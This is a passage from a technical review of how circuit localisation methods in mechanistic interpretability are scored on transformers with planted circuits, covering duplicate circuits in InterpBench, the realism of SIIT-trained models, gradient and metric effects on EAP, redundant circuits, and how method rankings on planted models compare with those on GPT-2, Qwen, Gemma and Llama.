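CPR also depends mostly on circuits much larger than the planted ones. The sizes are unevenly spaced, and 80% of the area lies between 20% and 100% of the edges. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size up to 10% and worked perfectly from 20% upwards would have a CPR of 0.85, higher than EAP's or GCL's. Yet the median planted circuit needs only 5.7% of the edges. A builder who knows the circuit can avoid this problem by also reporting faithfulness at its true size.

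In natural models too, a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour without matching the reference components, and the mismatch is harder to interpret. Seth and colleagues tested contextual decomposition (CD-T), which follows each component's contribution forward through the network without using gradients, on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The circuit it found reproduced the model's full performance with everything else set to zero. Yet its 15 top-ranked components included none of the 15 heads that Seth and colleagues used as the reference circuit. Twelve of those top-ranked components were MLPs, which the published analysis of IOI did not study. CD-T may have found the wrong components, or the reference may be incomplete. A test on a planted model could distinguish these explanations because its circuit is known.

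### How many separate circuits there are

An average over many models is informative only if the models test different things. In InterpBench, 56 of the 84 program-derived models have only 8 distinct circuits among them, so 48 are duplicates.

If a method has an AUROC of 0.99 on these 56 models and 0.80 on the other 28, its average is 0.93 over all 84 models but 0.84 when each circuit counts once. The duplicates are still useful for measuring how much a score varies when gradient descent produces different weights for the same circuit. A builder should first average over the models that share a circuit, then over circuits.

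Duplicates also make statistical evidence look stronger than it is, and the detailed results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that this affected their comparison. In 8 of their 16 models, all the circuit's components have exactly the same effect when ablated (to three decimal places for zero ablation), very probably because each of these circuits has only one component. If so, half of the 2024 comparison may have tested methods on nearly the same tiny circuit. Counting these eight as one leaves nine separate circuits, for which the smallest p-value the paired test can produce is 0.004. The reported 0.0004 would therefore overstate the evidence that ACDC beats node-wise Subnetwork Probing. The 2026 results also favour ACDC, with a median AUROC of 0.979 against 0.848 for node-wise Subnetwork Probing.

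Repeated circuits might also help explain why plain EAP did so much better in 2026. It was the worst of the five methods in 2024, but in 2026 it ranked third on AUROC with all thresholds and had the highest recall at the true size. Gupta and colleagues suspected that very small gradients in their models had harmed it, but the 2026 test models were also trained with SIIT. If EAP fails on one kind of simple circuit, a test set with eight copies of that circuit would lower its score far more than a set with one. Its mean AUROC in 2026 was 0.896, well below its median of 0.960, which fits this idea because it suggests a few bad failures. The choice between raw and absolute scores may also have contributed. Nobody has yet run the old and new evaluations on the same models, so the cause is uncertain.

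Duplicates create a further risk for a method that learns from answer keys, since a network could score well by memorising a circuit from training. Tan and colleagues therefore checked for related models by comparing five things: the text of the programs with names and constants removed, the structure of the programs, the functions the programs compute, the circuits after merging each head's inputs, and the circuits' shapes. They grouped models that matched in any of these respects, directly or through a chain of other matches. No group had models in both the training set and the test set, and the 16 test models all came from different groups.

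This screening left little data. Tan and colleagues removed 51 of the 84 models: 48 duplicates, one defective model and two related to test cases. The remaining 33 and 8 new ones make up the 25 training models and 16 test models. The defective model shows why released weights should be tested before anything is scored on them. A single wrong answer key can shift an average over 84 models by at most 0.012, but it can shift an average over 16 by 0.06, which is more than the gap between the top four methods in the 2026 AUROC ranking.

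Sixteen separate circuits are only enough to detect large differences between methods. If two methods are equally good, each should win on about half of the circuits. Under a sign test, one method has to win on at least 13 of the 16 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Distinguishing methods as close as ACDC and EAP-IG will require many more circuits that differ from one another, and builders should publish the score for each circuit so that others can add to the comparison.

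## What a score on planted circuits says about natural models

Researchers score localisation methods on planted circuits mainly to decide which method to trust on a natural model, where there is no known circuit to check their results against. This assumes that planted models resemble natural ones in the ways that affect how well the methods work, and that a natural model has one correct circuit. There is limited evidence for the first assumption and good reason to doubt the second.

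### How closely planted models resemble natural ones

Gupta and colleagues tested realism by training models on the same tasks in three ways: with SIIT, with IIT alone, and with ordinary supervised learning. They then measured how much the SIIT, IIT and compiled models resembled the ordinary one.

One test compared weights by plotting a histogram of the entries in the first MLP's output matrix for each `frac_prevs` model. The other test compared behaviour. It ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated every component that ACDC rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy as a curve for each model. A high correlation between two curves means that ablating the components ACDC rejects damages the two models similarly. The table gives the results, with the correlations averaged over five tasks.

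| Resemblance to the ordinarily trained model | Compiled | SIIT | IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between weight histograms (lower is closer) | 6.87 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between accuracy curves (higher is closer) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

On a larger set of 11 tasks, the SIIT models again had higher correlations than the compiled ones. SIIT removes much of what makes compiled weights odd.

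It is less clear that SIIT models are realistic. The IIT models came slightly closer to the ordinary ones on both measures, although their answer keys are wrong because components outside the circuit affect the output. Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between SIIT and IIT too small to support any substantial claim. They suggest that IIT models may correlate better with ordinary models because training restricts fewer of their components. If so, making the answer key reliable also makes the model somewhat less realistic.

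Both measures are also easy to satisfy. Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would destroy what the matrix computes without changing its histogram. Accuracy usually falls in any model as ACDC rejects more components, so two curves can correlate well even if the models work differently. The compiled models, for example, reach a correlation of 0.57 despite their strange weights.

The comparison models were also simpler than those in the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues gave the SIIT and ordinary models the same architecture as the compiled model, so they lacked the spare heads that most released InterpBench models have. The "natural" models were tiny transformers trained on a single algorithmic task. The results therefore show how SIIT models compare with other small models, but not with GPT-2.

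In the planted IOI model, patching the median circuit component changes 99% of the answers, and patching the other components has almost no effect. In GPT-2 small on the same task, the median is 1.4% for circuit components and 0.8% for the others. A method therefore needs much less precision to find the circuit in the planted model.

InterpBench's program-derived models also lack layer normalisation. Normalisation makes the apparent importance of one component depend on all the others. Suppose two components write perpendicular vectors of length 3 and 4. Their sum has length 5, and normalisation scales it to length 1, so the first component's share has length 0.6. If an experimenter deletes the second component's output, the sum has length 3 and the first component's share grows to 1. The first component's influence has risen by two thirds although its output is unchanged, and this can hide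 part of the damage from the deletion. A score on models without normalisation doesn't measure how well a method handles this effect.

### Is a planted circuit the worst case?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and have only one circuit each, so results may not carry over to larger models. But they argue that InterpBench still provides a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on state-of-the-art language models. "Easiest case" would be a clearer name, since the argument is that a method should do at least as badly on any harder model.

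This is true only if planted models are easier in every respect that matters to the method. Gupta and colleagues report a possible exception. They found very small gradients in their SIIT models, possibly because training continued until the models reached 100% on both IIA and SIIA. They suggest this could explain why EAP and Subnetwork Probing, which rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC.

The choice of loss may have made the problem worse. For tasks with discrete answers, Gupta and colleagues calculated EAP scores from the cross-entropy loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and $z$ is the logit of that answer, then

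$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = -(1-p).$$

In a task with two possible answers, the factor $1-p$ multiplies the score of every edge. This does not change the ranking of edges on a single prompt, but when the evaluator averages over prompts, a prompt with $p = 0.9$ counts 100 times as much as one with $p = 0.999$. The final ranking then mostly reflects the few prompts on which the model is least certain. EAP-IG also takes gradients closer to the corrupted prompt, where $p$ is usually lower, which may be why it did well on the same models.

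GPT-2 small's predictions are less certain. Its average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI corresponds to a probability of about 97% for the correct name, counting only the two names. Researchers can also remove the factor $1-p$ by using the logit difference as the metric. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses this metric to evaluate circuits. On its planted IOI model, plain EAP had an edge AUROC of 0.73, and two versions of EAP-IG had 0.71 and 0.81. Plain EAP was therefore not far behind on this model, though one model is not enough to settle the matter.

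EAP's poor result in 2024 may therefore have come from combining very confident models with a loss that flattens out at high confidence. Such a failure predicts little about language models. An evaluator whose method fails on a planted circuit should check the size of the gradients, then try another metric and another ablation. If the method still fails, that is much stronger evidence that it will fail elsewhere.

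Success on a planted circuit is even harder to extend to a language model, partly because language models are much larger. Suppose a method wrongly includes 2% of the edges outside the circuit. The median test graph of Tan and colleagues has about 111 such edges after the evaluator merges each head's inputs, so the method would add about two wrong edges. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, has 386,713 edges, so the same error rate would add about 7,700. If the true circuit had 1,000 edges, most of the edges the method returned would be wrong.

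In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) tested EAP-IG on this Llama model by looking for the circuit behind the model's answer to a single question instead of a whole task. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 25.9% of the graph, before its circuits did better than randomly chosen edges. Using more gradient steps did not help.

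Wu and Barez found evidence that the model doesn't need that many edges to answer such a question. Their method samples several candidate circuits and keeps the best. On an MMLU question, it found circuits that EAP-IG had missed, which used 1.3% of the edges and recovered about 60% of the model's performance.

They attribute the failure to noisy gradients on a single question and to EAP-IG scoring each edge separately although edges act in combination. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 1,000 edges recovered about 65% of the model's performance when EAP-IG averaged over the whole dataset, but less than 50% on average when it used one prompt at a time. Evaluations on planted circuits normally average over prompts too, so EAP-IG's high scores there are consistent with these results, but those scores predict little about how well it works in the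 harder single-prompt setting.

### When more than one circuit is correct

A planted model has one intended circuit, but a natural model may have many that pass every usual test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in multilayer perceptrons small enough to check exhaustively. They trained the networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network they illustrate has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It has 18 connections, so there are only 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep.

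They tested two ways of producing an explanation. The first finds a circuit that gives the same outputs as the model, then works out what each part of the circuit does. The second starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its variables, using interchange interventions to check the match. Neither gave a unique answer:

- several circuits reproduced the network's outputs without error;
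- a single circuit had several valid interpretations;
- several algorithms had an IIA of 100% on the same network;
- a single algorithm had an IIA of 100% at several places in the network.

Simple examples show how the last two can happen. Suppose a network decides whether the sum of three bits, $A + B + C$, is odd. One neuron computes $A + B$, and the next layer adds $C$ and checks whether the total is odd. An algorithm whose middle step is "compute the sum $A + B$" matches every intervention on that neuron. So does an algorithm whose middle step is "decide whether exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is 1", because $A + B$ affects the answer only by being odd or even. If another neuron copies the first, and the final step reads only the copy, the middle step can be assigned to either neuron.

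These results also apply to planted models, because IIA is one of the main checks builders use. An IIA of 100% shows that the planned algorithm fits the transformer, but other algorithms may fit it equally well. The strictness loss reduces this problem by stopping components outside the circuit from affecting the answer. A rival explanation then has to use the same components, so a key that lists whole heads and MLPs is safer than one that describes what each component computes.

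It is hard to say how much of this ambiguity to expect in a language model. XOR has only four inputs, and there are only 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, so a circuit can easily match by accident. A task with thousands of prompts would rule out many accidental matches, but a language model also has far more candidate circuits, too many to enumerate.

Redundancy is a more specific reason to expect several correct circuits. Suppose a computation has ten steps, and for each step the model has two components, either of which can do the step alone. A minimal circuit contains one component from each pair, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal circuits. All of them are perfectly faithful, and some share no components. If an answer key lists all 20 components, a method that returns a minimal circuit has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.5.

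The direction of the intervention also determines whether a method can detect such components. Two components' outputs might be combined with OR, so that the answer is "yes" if either is active, or with AND, so that both must be active. The table shows the effect of changing one component when both are active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one.

| Combination | Corrupt one component in a clean run | Restore one component in a corrupted run |
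|---|---|---|
| OR | no change | answer changes |
| AND | answer changes | no change |

ACDC starts from a clean run and corrupts edges, so at first neither route of an OR looks necessary. A method that only restored clean activations would find the OR and miss the AND. To detect both, an evaluator has to test by corrupting and by restoring, or intervene on several components together.

GPT-2 small has some redundancy of this kind, including its backup name mover heads. SIIT removes such behaviour from planted models. If a backup takes over when training patches a circuit component, the transformer's output no longer matches the high-level model's, and the IIT loss rises. A high score on an ordinary SIIT model is therefore no evidence that a method can handle backups.

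A builder could plant redundancy by including it in the high-level model. For example, two nodes could each detect whether the input contains an "x", and a third could answer "yes" if either has detected one. Training would reward the transformer for keeping both routes. As with any parallel routes, training would also have to patch both detectors at once in some steps. The answer key for such a model should list both routes and state whether a method earns full marks for finding only one.

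The best argument for testing whether methods recover planted circuits, despite this ambiguity, is that no other test measures recovery directly. If several circuits reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly, faithfulness cannot show which of them a method should have found. Mueller and colleagues included a planted model in their benchmark for a similar reason. They could not say what the best and worst possible faithfulness scores were for a realistic network, whereas a known circuit allows a measure with fixed limits.

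Faithfulness can also be unstable on natural models. Wu and Barez describe a question on which the full Llama model scored −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, where a positive score means that the model favoured the correct option over the average wrong one. A circuit of 5,000 edges scored 0.10. The usual formula divides the circuit's gain over the corrupted prompt by the model's gain, which gives a faithfulness of 2.15. A faithfulness of 1 would mean that the circuit matched the model's score, but here the circuit favours the correct option and the model does not. Wu and Barez propose a measure that penalises any departure from the model's score, which gives this circuit a faithfulness of 0.

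How much recovery matters depends on what someone wants from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. On this view, any of the 1,024 minimal circuits might do, and tests on the natural model itself matter most. Someone who wants to know every part of the model that can produce a behaviour, perhaps to remove that behaviour, needs a method that finds all 20 components. A planted model with deliberate redundancy would be a good test of such a method.

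### Rankings on planted and natural models

Scores on planted models would be useful if the same methods did well on natural models, even if the two kinds of model differ. Mueller and colleagues make the most direct comparison. They trained one planted IOI model, based on InterpBench, and calculated each method's edge AUROC on it. On four natural models, they scored the methods by circuit–model distance (CMD), for which lower is better.

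Besides EAP and EAP-IG, they tested five other methods:

- Exact edge patching measures the effect of each edge by actually intervening on it.
- Node attribution patching (NAP) is a version of EAP that scores individual dimensions of each component's output, and NAP-IG adds integrated gradients.
- Information flow routes does not intervene on the model. It scores an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input.
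- Uniform gradient sampling, which Li and Janson devised, learns a mask over all the edges together.

EAP-IG has two versions. One interpolates between the corrupted and clean prompts at the model's input, and the other does so at each layer's activations. The table gives the results for IOI. EAP appears three times because Mueller and colleagues ran it with different ablations. Dashes mark combinations that needed too much time or memory.

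| Method | AUROC, planted model | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, Gemma-2 2B | CMD, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| EAP, interchange | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
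| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship. Without the random scores, the rank correlation between methods' scores on the planted model and on GPT-2 small is about zero (−0.03). The correlation is much higher with the other natural models, at 0.65 for Qwen, 0.67 for Gemma and 0.62 for Llama, although only seven methods have scores on Gemma and Llama.

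The low correlation between the planted model and GPT-2 small is less damaging than it looks. It is low largely because of exact edge patching, which is the best method on GPT-2 small and the worst on the planted model. Without that method, the correlation rises to 0.35. The two natural models with complete results, GPT-2 small and Qwen, do not agree closely either, with a correlation of 0.47. On this small sample, the planted model predicts the order of methods on Qwen better than GPT-2 small does.

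The agreement is also lower because the metrics differ. On the planted models that Tan and colleagues used, the methods' average precision has a rank correlation of 0.71 with their circuit performance ratio (CPR), the area under the faithfulness curve. Changing the metric alone therefore produces about as much disagreement as there is between the planted model and Qwen, Gemma or Llama.

These correlations are all imprecise. With ten methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and with seven, about 0.79. Several of the methods are variants of EAP and probably make similar mistakes, which weakens the evidence further. Random scores should have an AUROC of 0.5 but averaged 0.44 over three attempts, so small differences in the planted column may be due to chance.

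For information flow routes, a respectable AUROC on this planted model did not predict success on larger models. The method does as well as one version of EAP-IG on the planted model but worse than random scores on Gemma and Llama. This may be because similarity between vectors identifies a circuit well when the model contains little else, but poorly when many unrelated components write large outputs.

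Exact edge patching seems to contradict the worst-case argument, because it fails on the planted model and does best on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because they ran it on fewer examples to save time, and because it tests each edge separately. Neither reason readily explains an AUROC of 0.28, which is well below chance. Reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.72, so the scores do contain information about the circuit. Important edges may have had large negative effects, which the evaluation ranked last. In that case, the failure would come from how the evaluators ordered the scores, and this example would not contradict the worst-case argument.

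The ablation that gave EAP its better scores differed between the planted model and natural ones. EAP did better with mean ablation than with interchanged activations on the planted model, but the reverse was true on all 11 combinations of natural model and task that Mueller and colleagues tested. They point out that their faithfulness measure uses interchanged activations, which favours methods that search in the same way. The comparison therefore doesn't show which setting finds the more accurate circuit, but it does show that someone who chose EAP's ablation by tuning on this planted model would get worse scores on the natural ones.

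In a public competition later in 2025, three teams submitted eight circuit localisation methods to the benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another found that the sign of an edge's EAP-IG score can change from one sample of prompts to another, and discarded edges with unstable signs. None of the submissions has a score on the planted model, so we cannot tell from the competition whether its improvements also help to recover a known circuit.

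Results in the competition varied widely between natural models. A method that scores whole paths from input to output had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, one of the best results, but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen. The method that discards unstable edges was among the best in most of its tests, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

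On CPR, their other metric, the best submission scored 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small. Its circuits therefore favoured the correct name far more strongly than the full model does, at least at some sizes. This is possible because a circuit can leave out the heads that push against the correct answer. On the planted models that Tan and colleagues tested, by contrast, faithfulness hardly ever rose above 1. Scores on a planted circuit without opposing components depend little on whether a method can tell helpful edges from harmful ones, an ability that matters a lot on natural models.

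The comparison between planted and natural rankings uses one planted model and four natural ones, and only two of the natural models have results for every method. Tan and colleagues used many more planted circuits in 2026 but no natural models, and they limit their conclusions accordingly. A better study would run the same methods on dozens of planted circuits and several natural models, and measure faithfulness on both. Any remaining disagreement between the rankings would then come from the models, not the metrics.

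### What a proof can certify

Another approach is to prove something about a circuit in the natural model. Faithfulness scores normally come from a sample of prompts, so the circuit could fail on a prompt outside the sample. A proof covers every input in a stated set. For XOR, checking all four inputs proves that a circuit always gives the same output as the network. When the inputs vary continuously, formal verification software can sometimes prove that a circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the model's output throughout a region of inputs.

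A proof can also establish that a circuit is minimal, which can mean that removing any single component breaks the circuit, or that no smaller circuit exists anywhere in the model. The second claim is much stronger and usually much harder to prove.

Neither kind of proof shows that a circuit is the only correct one. In the example with ten duplicated steps, each of the 1,024 minimal circuits could have a proof that it is faithful and that no smaller circuit exists. A proof also holds only for the stated inputs and ablation. A circuit that passes with mean ablation may fail with zero ablation, for the same reason that a planted model's answer key can change with the ablation.

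A proof guarantees how one particular circuit behaves, however that circuit was found, while a planted-circuit score estimates how often a method finds the intended parts, but only in the models that the builder made. Verification takes more computation as networks grow, so researchers will probably have to keep relying on sampled tests for large language models.

### Which claims a planted-circuit score supports

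The table assumes that the planted model has passed its checks and that the answer key matches the ablation.

| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The method recovers this circuit in this model. | Yes | The builder chose the circuit, so precision and recall are direct measurements. |
| One method recovers planted circuits better than another. | Yes, if the difference is large | Sixteen separate circuits cannot separate methods as close as ACDC and EAP-IG. |
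| A method that fails on planted circuits will fail on language models. | Partly | The failure may come from small gradients, the metric or the ablation. |
| The order of the methods will be similar on natural models. | Partly | Rank correlations range from −0.03 to 0.67, with only one planted model. |
| The best settings on planted models are the best on natural ones. | No | EAP's best ablation on the planted model was the worse choice in all 11 natural tests. |
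| A method that succeeds on planted circuits will succeed on language models. | No | Information flow routes did well on the planted model and worse than random on Gemma and Llama. |
| The method can deal with backup components. | No, unless the builder planted them | SIIT normally trains such components away. |
| The circuit that the method finds in a natural model is the only correct one. | No | Several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour perfectly. |
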